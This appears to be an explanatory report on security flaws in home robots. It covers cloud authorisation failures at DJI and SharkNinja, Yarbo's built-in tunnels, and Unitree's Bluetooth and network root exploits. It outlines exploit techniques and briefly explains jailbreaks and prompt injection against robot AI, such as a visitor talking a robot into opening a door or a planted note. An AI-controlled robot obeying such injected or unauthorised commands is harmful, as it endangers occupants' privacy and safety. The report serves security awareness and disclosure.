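# Security risks of home robots with cameras and microphones: unauthorised access, key copying and jailbreaking

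## Home robots, their sensors and the ways into them

A home robot is a machine for household use that senses its surroundings and moves. The most familiar kind is the robot vacuum, and the newest is the humanoid, which is about as tall as a person and has two arms and two hands. Many home robots have cameras and microphones, and most connect to the internet through the home's Wi-Fi so that the owner can control them from a phone app and the maker can update them from its servers. In security terms, each one is a networked computer with sensors and motors. Its attack surface is every point where an outsider could try to get into it or influence it, including the radios, the app, the home network and the maker's servers. Now that makers build in AI models that follow spoken requests, the attack surface also includes the microphone and the camera.

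On 28 July 2026 the FCC, the US regulator of radio equipment, barred new foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" from sale. According to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*, the legal definition covers nearly every ground robot that runs on software, senses its surroundings, connects wirelessly and weighs over 2 kg including its dock. An Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews adds that the software may run on the robot or on remote servers. The rule covers robot vacuums and robotic lawn mowers but not fixed robot arms. The ban is a poor guide to which models are safe, because exemptions depend on where a company designs and builds the robot, and models authorised earlier stay on sale. The weight limit also excludes lighter robots from the ban, although a 1 kg camera on wheels raises much the same privacy problem as a 4 kg one.

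### What is on sale

A robot vacuum cleans one floor of a home. Simple models navigate with bump sensors. More expensive ones draw a floor plan using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, or a camera that recognises cables and shoes. Some also have a microphone for spoken commands. DJI's Romo has a camera and a microphone and makes a floor plan, and a flaw in early 2026 exposed all three. The Decoder lists Roborock, Ecovacs, Dreame, Xiaomi and Narwal, all Chinese companies, as market leaders. The Roomba brand now also belongs to a Chinese company, Picea.

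Pet-monitoring and telepresence robots are designed to send video. A pet-monitoring robot is a small camera on wheels, usually with a microphone and speaker, that the owner drives from a phone to check on a pet. A telepresence robot adds a screen, so that a relative elsewhere can drive it up to someone and talk. Neither normally has an arm, so an intruder who took control of one could look, listen and speak inside the house but could hardly handle anything there.

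Robot dogs walk on four legs, so they can cross thresholds that stop a robot vacuum. The best-known affordable ones come from Unitree, a Chinese company that also leads the world market for humanoids. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an overview from CIIRC, a robotics institute in Prague, notes that one recorded Bluetooth flaw affects firmware (built-in software that the maker can update) shared by Unitree's dogs and humanoids. Unitree's G1 humanoid has a depth camera, LiDAR, four microphones, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Its buyers so far include many robotics laboratories.

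NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is the humanoid whose maker aims it most directly at households. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists two wide-angle cameras, four microphones, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a 5G mobile link. NEO stands 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and can carry 55 pounds. Each hand has 22 degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways to move, and *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) adds that the hands have touch sensing and force control. Because a robot with its own 5G link need not go through the home router, unplugging the Wi-Fi may not disconnect it.

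Few people outside 1X have lived with a NEO. The company opened pre-orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment, according to Merritt (2026) in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* gives the plant's first-year capacity as 10,000 robots, and heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first private deliveries. On 3 November 2026, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*. Claims about its security therefore rest mostly on 1X's own description and a few press trials.

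### How a robot differs from a fixed camera

Some staff at 1X use NEO heads without bodies to run their homes, which allows a rough comparison with the complete robot. Koetsier describes a video from the company's chief designer in which someone asks one such head, a factory reject, to pick a film. It switches on the television, works through the menus and starts *The Lord of the Rings*. A head like that is a smart speaker with cameras, and anyone who broke into it would get one view of one room.

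An intruder who controls a home robot can move its camera around the house. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that this changes the privacy problem in kind, because someone can steer a robot to record people in private settings or to seek out children. The owner of a fixed camera decides once where it points, but a robot's owner depends on software to keep it out of the bathroom. 1X promises "no go" zones, according to the trade publication The Robot Report, but an intruder with full control of the robot's computer might be able to switch them off.

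To move around a home without collisions, a robot also has to map the walls and furniture, which creates a floor plan that no single fixed camera could produce. CIIRC points out that motor positions and distance travelled, gathered over a long period, also reveal movement patterns and, indirectly, the layout of rooms.

Hands are, in principle, the most important difference between a home robot and a camera, though in 2026 they matter less in practice. A break-in to a camera yields information, whereas an attack on a robot can cause property damage, bodily injury and violations of physical privacy, according to Sinha and colleagues. In 1X's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise that NEO will open doors for guests from the first day. But the machines are slow. In an early press trial, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge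 and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. A person in a virtual-reality headset was steering it throughout.

Autonomy is improving, though from a low base. Figure, a Californian rival, tested its humanoid on tasks involving living rooms, towels and beds in 30 homes that were new to the robot. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that it completed 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the robot is not on sale to consumers. An intruder who took over a humanoid today would be limited by its clumsiness. The worrying exception is opening a door, the ability a burglar would want most, which BGR's *Your Future Robot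 Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* counts among the few things NEO can do without human help.

### Where a camera image goes

Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum with a camera is at work and opens the app to look at the living room.

The robot's own computer processes the camera's images first, and much of the time they never leave the robot. To avoid a shoe, for example, the software detects it in a frame, steers round it and overwrites the frame. When the owner watches from work, the computer compresses and encrypts the video and sends it over Wi-Fi to the home router. Home routers normally block connections that begin outside, so the owner's phone cannot simply connect to the robot. Instead, both usually connect to the maker's server. The robot keeps its connection open all day, the app logs in, and the server relays the video. In some designs the server only helps the phone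 and robot connect, and the video then travels directly between them.

Encrypting pictures between the robot and the server, and between the server and the phone, stops a neighbour or an internet provider from viewing them. The server can still view the pictures and store readable copies unless the maker encrypts them end to end, so that only the robot and the phone hold the key.

If the owner asks the robot a question or gives it a chore, another copy may go to an AI model. A large language model (LLM), which is trained on text, can turn spoken or written requests into plans and commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Sinha and colleagues observe that many robot models are too large to run on the robot, so makers run them on cloud computers, which may belong to another company. Anyone who got into that connection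 could intercept the camera stream, send movement commands, or alter the images before they reach the model. 1X describes NEO's language model as built in and gives the robot a powerful Nvidia chip, but "built in" does not necessarily mean that every request is processed on the robot.

The robot's data may end up with a person, such as a relative with a shared login, a support engineer, or a worker who labels pictures to train the next model. With NEO, that person can be a 1X employee who steers the robot through a chore. Sandoval (2026), in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, adds that the company records the process for future learning. Control by a person elsewhere who sees through the robot's cameras is called teleoperation.

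Makers and reviewers often call such devices "always on", which can mean several things. A docked robot vacuum is powered and connected to the maker's server, ready for a command, but its camera may be idle. A robot that answers to its name has to process sound continuously to detect the name, though it can do this on board and discard what it hears. 1X says that NEO recognises when someone is addressing it and listens only when appropriate, but its microphones must still pick up speech for it to recognise this. Recording sound or video, or streaming it to a server, is a further step.

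A robot may also send its maker telemetry, which is data about the robot's state and surroundings. CIIRC summarises two 2025 studies by the security company Alias Robotics, in which a Unitree G1 sent data such as battery level, motor positions and running services to remote servers every 300 seconds. CIIRC cautions that the public evidence on the G1 comes mainly from these two studies, and that nobody has repeated them at scale across firmware versions.

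Home robots can do some of their work without the internet. A robot vacuum can clean, steer and avoid furniture using its own computer, and many models have a start button. Mapping with the G1 only requires the operator to be on the same local network as the robot. Viewing the camera from work, receiving updates, calling in a remote operator and using a cloud AI model all require an internet connection. According to CIIRC, a G1 kept offline loses remote management and some of its AI functions.

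### The vocabulary of access

Authentication means checking who a user or device is, for example by requiring a password in an app. *Hacking Embodied AI*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, describes how outsiders could view live camera feeds from Unitree's Go1 robot dog through an exposed web interface without authentication.

Authorisation means checking what a user or device is allowed to see or do. A babysitter's login, for example, might start the vacuum but not open its camera. Authorisation can fail even when authentication, the check on who the user is, works, and vice versa. DJI's servers recognised a Romo user but did not limit his access to his own robot.

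Owners mostly notice firmware when a vacuum installs an update overnight. Makers use these updates to fix security holes, so a robot that stops receiving them keeps whatever flaws it has. This could happen to foreign robots under the American ban. The FCC lets makers keep updating those it has already authorised, but it has confirmed that permission only up to 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*.

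Root access to a robot is full administrator control of its computer. An owner can use the app to send a vacuum to clean the kitchen, but someone with root access can install new software on it, read its stored Wi-Fi password, block its updates and, if software controls the recording light, keep that light off while the vacuum records.

Many robots use Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), a short-range radio link, during first set-up. A new vacuum, for example, does not yet have the home's Wi-Fi password, so the phone sends it over BLE. Recorded Future describes a flaw in this step on several Unitree models that let anyone within radio range gain root access. The attack was also wormable, meaning it could spread from one robot to another without user action.

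Robots that run AI models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that a person uses to get an AI model to do what its rules forbid. For example, a visitor might talk a robot into opening a door it was ordered to keep shut. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, sees or hears, such as a note on the doormat, and the model obeys them as if they came from its user.

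### Four attackers

Sinha and colleagues separate misuse, in which someone uses a robot's intended abilities for harm, from attacks that exploit flaws in its software, servers or training. The distinction helps to sort the people who might try either, because they differ in what they need and what they could gain.

A stranger on the internet needs a flaw in the maker's servers, a stolen password or an exposed interface to get into a home robot. The attack can come from anywhere, and one flaw can give access to robots in thousands of homes at once. The attacker often doesn't know whose home they are seeing and is often too far away to burgle it. The likely gains are pictures, recordings and the chance to frighten people.

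Someone within radio range, such as a neighbour or a person in a parked car, can attack the BLE link or the Wi-Fi directly, even if the maker's servers are secure. This attacker can reach only a few homes but knows the address of each, and could use what the robot reveals to plan a visit.

A guest or a person at the door with no technical skill can still reach the robot through its camera and microphones, by making a spoken request, holding up a sign or talking through the letterbox. 1X promises that its robot recognises when someone is addressing it, but this does not necessarily mean that it recognises who is speaking. If it takes orders from any voice in the room, a guest can command it without having to get past any authentication.

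An employee or contractor of the manufacturer does not need to exploit a security flaw, because the job comes with access. The safeguards against misuse are authorisation, records of who viewed what, and a way for the owner to notice. SMARTmania reports that the owner of a NEO robot has to schedule the session and let the operator in, and that the light rings at the robot's ears change colour while the operator is connected. If a staff login is enough to gain access, an outsider who steals one over the internet can see whatever the employee could.

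## Access through the maker's servers

In 2026 two people found that an ordinary customer could gain much the same access to strangers' robots as the maker's staff. Each had bought a robot vacuum and extracted the credential that identifies it to the maker's servers, which also accepted that credential for other people's robots.

### How a robot and its app exchange messages

Apart from live video, much of the traffic between a home and the maker's servers consists of short messages. DJI and SharkNinja, the American company behind Shark vacuums, both send these using a protocol called MQTT, which relays them through a server called a broker. Each message carries a label, or topic, that usually contains the robot's serial number. A device can publish messages to a topic and subscribe to a topic to receive what others publish there.

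Suppose an owner wants the kitchen cleaned before getting home. The exchange runs roughly like this:

1. The robot connects to the broker and presents its credential, which may be a certificate (a digital identity document that the maker installs on the robot) or a token (a long string of characters that the maker's system issues).
2. The broker checks that the credential is genuine and lets the robot in.
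3. The robot subscribes to the topic for its own commands and starts publishing telemetry. A DJI Romo does so every three seconds, giving its serial number, the rooms it is cleaning, the distance it has travelled and the obstacles it has met.
4. The owner's app connects with a credential of its own and subscribes to the robot's topics, which is how the map appears on the phone.
5. The owner taps "clean kitchen", the app publishes the command to the robot's command topic, and the broker delivers it.

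Step 2 is authentication, and steps 3 to 5 also require authorisation for each topic. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares each robot's part of the system to a private inbox in the cloud. If the broker skips the authorisation check, any authenticated user can open every robot's inbox.

If a maker's message broker does not check who owns a robot, an attacker can use the genuine credential from a robot bought in a shop instead of a stolen password. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this, because the broker sends messages to the attacker as it would to any other customer. Makers can also omit the ownership check in other parts of their systems. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), until July 2026 a Unitree cloud service gave a G1 humanoid's secret key to any logged-in account without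 checking who owned the robot.

### The DJI Romo

Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company and is not a security professional, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller because it sounded fun. The Verge first reported his story in February 2026, and Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reproduces its report.

The controller needed a program that could communicate with DJI's servers as the DJI app does. According to DroneXL (2026), he used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how the app communicates, and then built his own client. The client also needed a credential, so he extracted his robot's token, which was meant to prove that he owned that specific device (Lichtenberg, 2026). When the client connected, about 7,000 robots in 24 countries responded.

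The AI assistant saved him the tedious work of decoding the protocol, and it may have made the project possible for someone who would otherwise have given up. But it did not have to get past any protection on the server, because DJI's broker had no access rules for individual topics. DroneXL reports that any client that had logged in could read all of them.

According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the man's credentials gave him access to live camera feeds, microphone audio, maps and status data. He demonstrated some of this live to The Verge's reporter on a Tuesday, probably 10 February judging by DJI's patch dates. Within nine minutes, his laptop had catalogued 6,700 DJI devices and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. He could reach over 10,000 devices when DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers, were included.

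The reporter wondered whether the AI had made up the robots, so he asked a colleague, who had just reviewed a Romo, for its 14-digit serial number. Azdoufal needed only that number to see, correctly, that the robot was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. Within minutes he also had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home on a laptop in another country.

The public evidence for video and sound is less direct. DJI had blocked driving, viewing and listening by the day of the demonstration, so the reporter saw strangers' maps and status messages but not their rooms. Azdoufal did open the live video from his own Romo without its security PIN, and he says he had earlier tested the camera and microphone with a friend. Gonzague Dambricourt, a French IT executive who tried a read-only version of the program, told the reporter that he could watch his own Romo's camera before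 he had even paired the robot with his account. DJI later conceded that the flaw could have let outsiders see live video, though it called the possibility "theoretical". That admission and the tests on the owners' own robots make it credible that the flaw gave access to video and sound. Popular Science reports that Azdoufal chose not to exploit that access.

DJI's account of the repair changed. It told The Verge, in a statement received at 12:28 pm on the Tuesday, that it had resolved the issue the week before. About half an hour later, thousands of robots appeared on Azdoufal's screen. DJI then said that it had found "a backend permission validation issue" in an internal review in late January, released a first patch on 8 February and completed a second on 10 February. It said the first patch had not reached all of its servers. By Wednesday morning, Azdoufal's program no longer showed any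 robots, including his own.

Azdoufal does not believe that DJI found the flaw by itself. DJI maintains that it did, and adds in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that two independent researchers later reported the same flaw through its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting security problems. DJI's statements on possible abuse differ slightly. It told The Verge that nearly all the activity it had traced came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". On its website, DJI mentions no exceptions and says it found no evidence of misuse of customers' data. A few unexplained intrusions would be compatible with both statements.

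Azdoufal and DJI also disagreed about encryption, though both were right on the technical facts. Azdoufal said that everything on the broker was readable. DJI replied that Romo traffic had always travelled under TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections. TLS protects messages only as far as the broker, so any client with permission to read them there sees plain text. DJI also pointed out that it stores data from Romos in places such as Europe on American servers. The security researcher Kevin Finisterre told The Verge that a server's location does not stop DJI's staff in China from logging in to it. Azdoufal had been in Barcelona when he read data from several continents.

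Some flaws remained after the broker was closed. Azdoufal said that owners could still view video from their own Romo without the PIN, and that he had found another flaw, which The Verge considered too serious to describe until DJI had fixed it. In March, DroneXL (2026) reported that DJI had paid $30,000 to a researcher it did not name, for a single discovery. Azdoufal had shown The Verge the payment email. By then, DJI had fixed the PIN problem and promised to finish a broader upgrade within a month to address the deeper architectural faults. It is unclear whether that upgrade included the flaw The Verge withheld. DJI has since released a second-generation Romo, which has "robust new privacy measures" according to TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum*.

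The first model went on sale with the flaw even though, according to DJI's statement, it already held three security certifications, including one for ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer products.

### Shark vacuums

In July 2026 a researcher who publishes as tokay0 disclosed a similar mistake in a much larger fleet. He had taken apart his own Shark RV2320EDUS vacuum and copied the certificate from its storage, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026). He needed a screwdriver and physical access to one robot for this, but did everything afterwards over the internet. SharkNinja's broker runs on Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which ties each certificate to a policy listing what its holder may read and write. The policy on this certificate did not limit the holder to one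 vacuum.

The consequences were more serious than with the Romo because many Shark vacuums also run commands with root access when the cloud sends them. An outsider could therefore take over a vacuum as well as read its messages. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), Edwin Shuttleworth, who tests systems by breaking into them for the security company Finite State, called the case "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". He described a chain of weaknesses in which poor hardware protection let an attacker extract a certificate, the cloud accepted it for other people's devices, and those devices ran whatever commands arrived. Each weakness might have looked minor to someone testing only the firmware or only the cloud.

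To test the attack, tokay0 bought a different Shark model as a target. Using the certificate from the RV2320EDUS, he took control of the second vacuum, drove it around and watched the live feed from its camera. According to CyberInsider (2026), the vacuums he tested also stored the home's Wi-Fi password in readable form and kept a map of the home. He ran the attack only on these two machines, both of which he owned.

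The second vacuum's certificate was correctly restricted, so nobody could have used it to attack other vacuums. But the second vacuum still obeyed commands sent with the faulty certificate, so an owner whose vacuum has a sound certificate is at risk as long as someone else's has a faulty one. It is unclear which models have the fault. The Hacker News describes the second vacuum's firmware as several years newer than the first's, and tokay0 infers that SharkNinja corrected its certificates at some point without replacing the old ones. CyberInsider describes the second vacuum's firmware as older and suggests that the fault was introduced later.

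#### What the 1.5 million serial numbers count

Reports of the Shark flaw often lead with large numbers, and tokay0's own headline referred to millions of vulnerable vacuums. He monitored traffic in one AWS region for 24 hours and recorded 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers in about 10.5 million messages. Of those devices, 673,816 (44%) sent a type of response that he takes as proof that they have the command feature.

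A serial number in the researcher's records means that a Shark device was in contact with the broker that day. It does not show that an outsider had accessed the device or could have. A response of the right type is better evidence that an attack would have worked, although he did not try one on those devices. A vacuum counts as hacked only if it receives and runs an outsider's command, which he demonstrated on one vacuum. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) adds that there was no public evidence of attackers using the flaw against customers.

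Reports differ on whether tokay0 sent anything to other people's vacuums. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, the 673,816 devices replied to "a command probe", and Rogerson uses nearly the same words. That would mean tokay0 had sent something to hundreds of thousands of strangers' vacuums. The Hacker News and Vacuum Wars describe him only as watching traffic, which fits better with his statement that he tested only his own machines.

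The figures could also understate exposure, because they omit vacuums that were offline that day and those in other AWS regions. A certificate from one region does not work in another, but an attacker could buy a vacuum in each region and look for the same fault. On the other hand, not every Shark vacuum has a camera, and neither total shows how many do.

#### Four months to a server-side fix

According to tokay0, he contacted SharkNinja on 1 March and sent the details on 11 March. The company acknowledged them the next day. On 27 April it told him that his report was under review, and on 3 July it promised to send him a completion date by 10 July. He heard nothing and published on 13 July, withholding his scripts because the flaw had not been fixed. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that he dates the repair to 20 July. That was 131 days after SharkNinja received the details and seven days after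 he published. SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" the vulnerability.

SharkNinja could have found the fault earlier with an AWS audit service that checks for this sort of over-broad policy and rates it critical. According to tokay0, the company played down the severity and questioned whether the flaw needed a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. He applied for one himself on 11 June and had received no answer when he published. Companies that use the catalogue to track security problems would therefore not have found the flaw there.

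### Remote access that the maker builds in

DJI and SharkNinja had failed to restrict what a customer's credential could open. Yarbo, which sells robots that mow lawns, blow leaves and clear snow, had deliberately built a way into its machines for its own engineers. Andreas Makris, a German security researcher, reported in 2026 that each robot opens a tunnel, a standing connection to an outside server through which someone can log in to the robot. The router allows this connection because the robot starts it from inside the home network.

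All the robots had the same root password, so anyone who learned it from one machine had it for all of them. Fox News' *Robot mower flaw could open your home network* reports that the tunnel starts automatically, restarts if stopped and may come back if removed. Sims explains in *Your Yarbo lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network* that an owner could change the password, but the next firmware update restored the old one. Makris needed only a robot's serial number to drive it and open its camera feeds.

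Fox News reports roughly 6,000 affected robots, while TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?* describes a live map with more than 11,000 devices. Sims puts about 5,000 of these in the United States. The Fox News figure may leave out inactive machines. As with Shark, neither total is a count of break-ins.

An outsider could do more damage with a Yarbo than with a vacuum. From Germany, Makris took control of a 200-pound mower outside a family home in upstate New York while a reporter from The Verge lay in its path. ACS's *Hacker hijacks robotic lawnmowers across the world* cites this as proof that a hacker can override the built-in safety mechanisms. According to Sims, Makris could restart a robot even while its owner was using the emergency stop. He could see owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact GPS positions. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that a journalist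 used a robot's data to find the front door of one owner, a retired Microsoft network architect, even though he had put his mower on a separate guest network with its own filtering. A guest network can keep a compromised robot from reaching the family's laptops, but it does not stop the robot from sending its location to the maker.

Yarbo first replied that the remote access was a deliberate design decision, which let it solve customers' mechanical and software problems quickly. It later accepted that Makris's core technical findings were accurate, and its co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann blamed "historical design choices". The company turned off the diagnostic tunnels, reset the root passwords and began giving each robot its own credentials. It kept some remote access but promised to limit who could use it and to record each use. Neither Makris nor the Verge reporter found this convincing, according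 to TechRadar.

A year earlier, in 2025, Makris and Finisterre, the researcher who later commented on the Romo, disclosed a similar tunnel in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. The tunnel was preinstalled and ran through another company's remote-access service. Anyone who held the management key for that service could find connected robots and reach them over the internet. Unitree replied that hackers had obtained the key illegally. It said it had replaced the key and then shut the tunnel down, and that its later robots were not affected. The Go1 was an old model by then, so Unitree gave up less by closing the tunnel than Yarbo would have by ending remote support for its current product.

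There is a reasonable case for remote support, since few owners can diagnose a faulty mower themselves. Makris objects that Yarbo's access was always on, when the company could have waited for an owner to ask for help. 1X requires NEO owners to approve each remote operator, which is closer to what he wants, provided that the robot's software enforces the rule.

### Why a server flaw scales and how makers repair it

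A maker's server applies the same rules to thousands or millions of robots, so one badly written rule puts all of them at risk. An attacker needs little more effort or equipment to reach many robots than to reach one. Azdoufal and tokay0 each needed only one vacuum, and neither had to know where any other customer lived.

The same arrangement lets the maker fix a flaw quickly once it decides to act. A company using AWS can replace an over-broad policy with a narrower one, and the change immediately applies to every certificate that uses the policy. Neither SharkNinja's nor DJI's customers had to install anything. A flaw in a robot's firmware takes longer to fix, because each machine has to download the update and some will be switched off or offline. When SlashGear covered the Yarbo case, Yarbo had fixed some problems in its app but not the most serious ones, which were in the robots' firmware.

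Server repairs can be incomplete. DJI's first patch, for example, missed some of its machines. Owners have no practical way to check whether a repair is complete. Before SharkNinja's fix, a Shark owner's only option was to disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi, which also meant losing the app, the cleaning schedule and the maps.

Fixing the server also does not recover data an intruder has already copied. Cautious Shark owners can change their Wi-Fi password to make a stolen one useless, but a stolen floor plan stays accurate unless the home's layout changes.

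## Access over Bluetooth and the home network

The flaws at DJI and SharkNinja let people reach strangers' robots from anywhere in the world. An attacker near the house can also get in through the robot's own radios. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers took control of robot vacuums, robot dogs and humanoids through the Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE) link used for set-up.

### Why set-up begins over Bluetooth

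Most home robots have no keyboard or screen for entering a Wi-Fi password, so the owner types it into a phone app. The app can send the password to the robot over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), which connects the two devices directly, without a router.

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a security analysis of Unitree's Go2 robot dog, describes how the app connects to the robot. The app finds the robot and exchanges a short handshake with it over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), then sends the Wi-Fi name, password and a country code. Once the robot is online, the app switches to a faster connection that carries video and movement commands. This connection relies on the trust set up over BLE, so a weak handshake puts the camera and movement controls at risk as well as the Wi-Fi settings.

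The Bluetooth link used for set-up is hard to protect because the robot has to accept a message from an unfamiliar phone before it has an internet connection to check who owns that phone. Makers can address this with pairing, in which two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key, often after a person confirms a code. They can also print a different code on each robot, or open the link only for a few minutes after someone presses a button on it. All three methods require someone to be next to the robot during set-up.

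Three mistakes in the set-up link can give an attacker access to the robot. If the robot does not require pairing or an equivalent check, any device in range can start a session. If every unit has the same key, a person who extracts it from one robot can use it on all the others, as with Yarbo's root password. If the robot does not check the text it receives, an attacker can send a command in place of a Wi-Fi password, and the robot may run it. Researchers have found all three mistakes in Unitree's robots.

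### UniPwn

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a Bluetooth attack on Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. They had earlier found the remote-access tunnel in Unitree's Go1. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), UniPwn was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

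The robots encrypted their set-up messages, but every unit used the same key, which Makris had already published in July. The only other check was whether the connecting device sent one fixed word. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the security group AHA!'s record of the flaw, concludes that this amounts to no authentication.

An attacker who had passed this check could then exploit a command injection flaw. The robot inserted the Wi-Fi name and password into a command that it ran with root access, without checking them for other commands. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE, the flaw affects both robot dogs and humanoids because their firmware derives from the same code.

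An attacker within radio range needed a device with BLE and the published key, but no Unitree account, physical contact with the robot or action by its owner. The official severity score of 7.3 out of 10 is based on an attacker who already has some access rights. AHA! calls that "somewhat misleading", because a separate flaw lets anyone bypass the login.

The researchers' published example only restarted the robot, but it gave complete access. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could hide a malicious program in the robot's start-up routine, send data out and block new firmware without the owner knowing. The maker could then not remove the program with an update.

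The researchers contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!, the company said on 20 July that a fix might take years. IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped replying that month, and the researchers went public in September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send out updates soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not fix the flaw.

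Unitree also said that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only if the user authorises it, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). Working offline is relevant to complaints about telemetry, but it does not protect against UniPwn, because the BLE link also works on a robot that has never been online.

The flaw may have remained on some machines after that promise. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) showed the YouTuber Benn Jordan running commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password. This is the same type of flaw, although the dog may have had old firmware. In September, *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (Humanoid.guide, 2026), citing Tech Times, reported that independent researchers had not documented a public patch and that current firmware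 still had the weak authentication design. Work on the G1 published a few weeks earlier suggests that this was no longer entirely true of every model.

### UniBLEed

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways of gaining root access to Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot, under the name UniBLEed. The flaws affect firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, and he reproduced them on four robots, according to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) in the Russian security magazine Хакер. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree lists the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed whether its other robots have the same flaws.

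#### The network flaw, CVE-2026-76639

The G1 EDU has an AI chatbot service that lets users upload documents as background knowledge. The service did not properly check the names of the uploaded files, which can include a path to a different folder. Through this flaw, known as path traversal, an attacker could place a file where another program on the robot would run it with root access.

The attacker did not need a login but had to be on the same network as the robot. Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that the G1 runs its own Wi-Fi access point, so the attacker could either plug in a cable or join the robot's Wi-Fi. The attack worked through an ordinary upload function, added for an AI feature, and did not require jailbreaking the chatbot's language model.

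#### The Bluetooth flaw, CVE-2026-76640

The attack over Bluetooth was longer and combined several weaknesses:

1. The robot accepted an opening request without pairing and sent back its secret key in encrypted form. Only Unitree's servers could decrypt it.
2. Unitree's cloud service decrypted the key for him, because it did not yet check who owned a robot.
3. With the key, Laflamme passed the robot's authentication and gained access to its Wi-Fi settings. The robot did not check these properly, so he could make it join a hotspot that he controlled.
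4. The set-up program also had a buffer overflow, which means that it could write more data than the memory reserved for it could hold and so overwrite what lay next to it. Laflamme used this to run a command with root access. He first needed to know where the program sat in the robot's memory, and he found that out with the network flaw.

Encrypting the key before sending it, so that only the maker can read it, is a reasonable design, but it failed because of the same missing ownership check that exposed the DJI Romo. A robot's Bluetooth security can therefore depend on a remote server.

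The design also suggests that Unitree had fixed part of UniPwn, because Laflamme would not have needed to get each robot's own key from the cloud if the old shared key had still worked. The latest G1 firmware that AHA! lists as tested for UniPwn is 1.4.4, just before the earliest version listed for UniBLEed, so Unitree may have replaced the shared key between those versions. But the robots still accepted connections without pairing and failed to check Wi-Fi settings properly.

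Laflamme took about three months to develop the attack, which required a free Unitree account and being within Bluetooth range. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, stresses that he used no exotic tools, only a decompiled phone app, a firmware encryption scheme that researchers had already broken and a decades-old type of memory flaw. Even so, VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the attack as highly complex. The Bluetooth flaw has a severity score of 7.7, compared with 8.7 for the network flaw.

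Both attacks gave root access to the computer that controls the G1's camera, speaker and motors. According to Laflamme, an attacker could spy through the robot, replace its onboard AI models or turn off its collision detection. He points out that the robot weighs about 90 pounds and could badly hurt a child it ran into.

#### Unitree's response and the missing version number

Unitree responded much better to Laflamme's report than it had to UniPwn. According to Paganini, the company added the ownership check to its cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000 on 6 August, and Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that his total reward was $6,700.

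The cloud fix stopped strangers from obtaining the key to someone else's robot. But the robot itself still accepted the opening request without pairing and still had the buffer overflow. The Hacker News reports that at the time of disclosure the attack remained possible for anyone with access to the owner's account or who already held the key. Someone who had collected keys before July could therefore have kept using them, unless Unitree also changed the keys.

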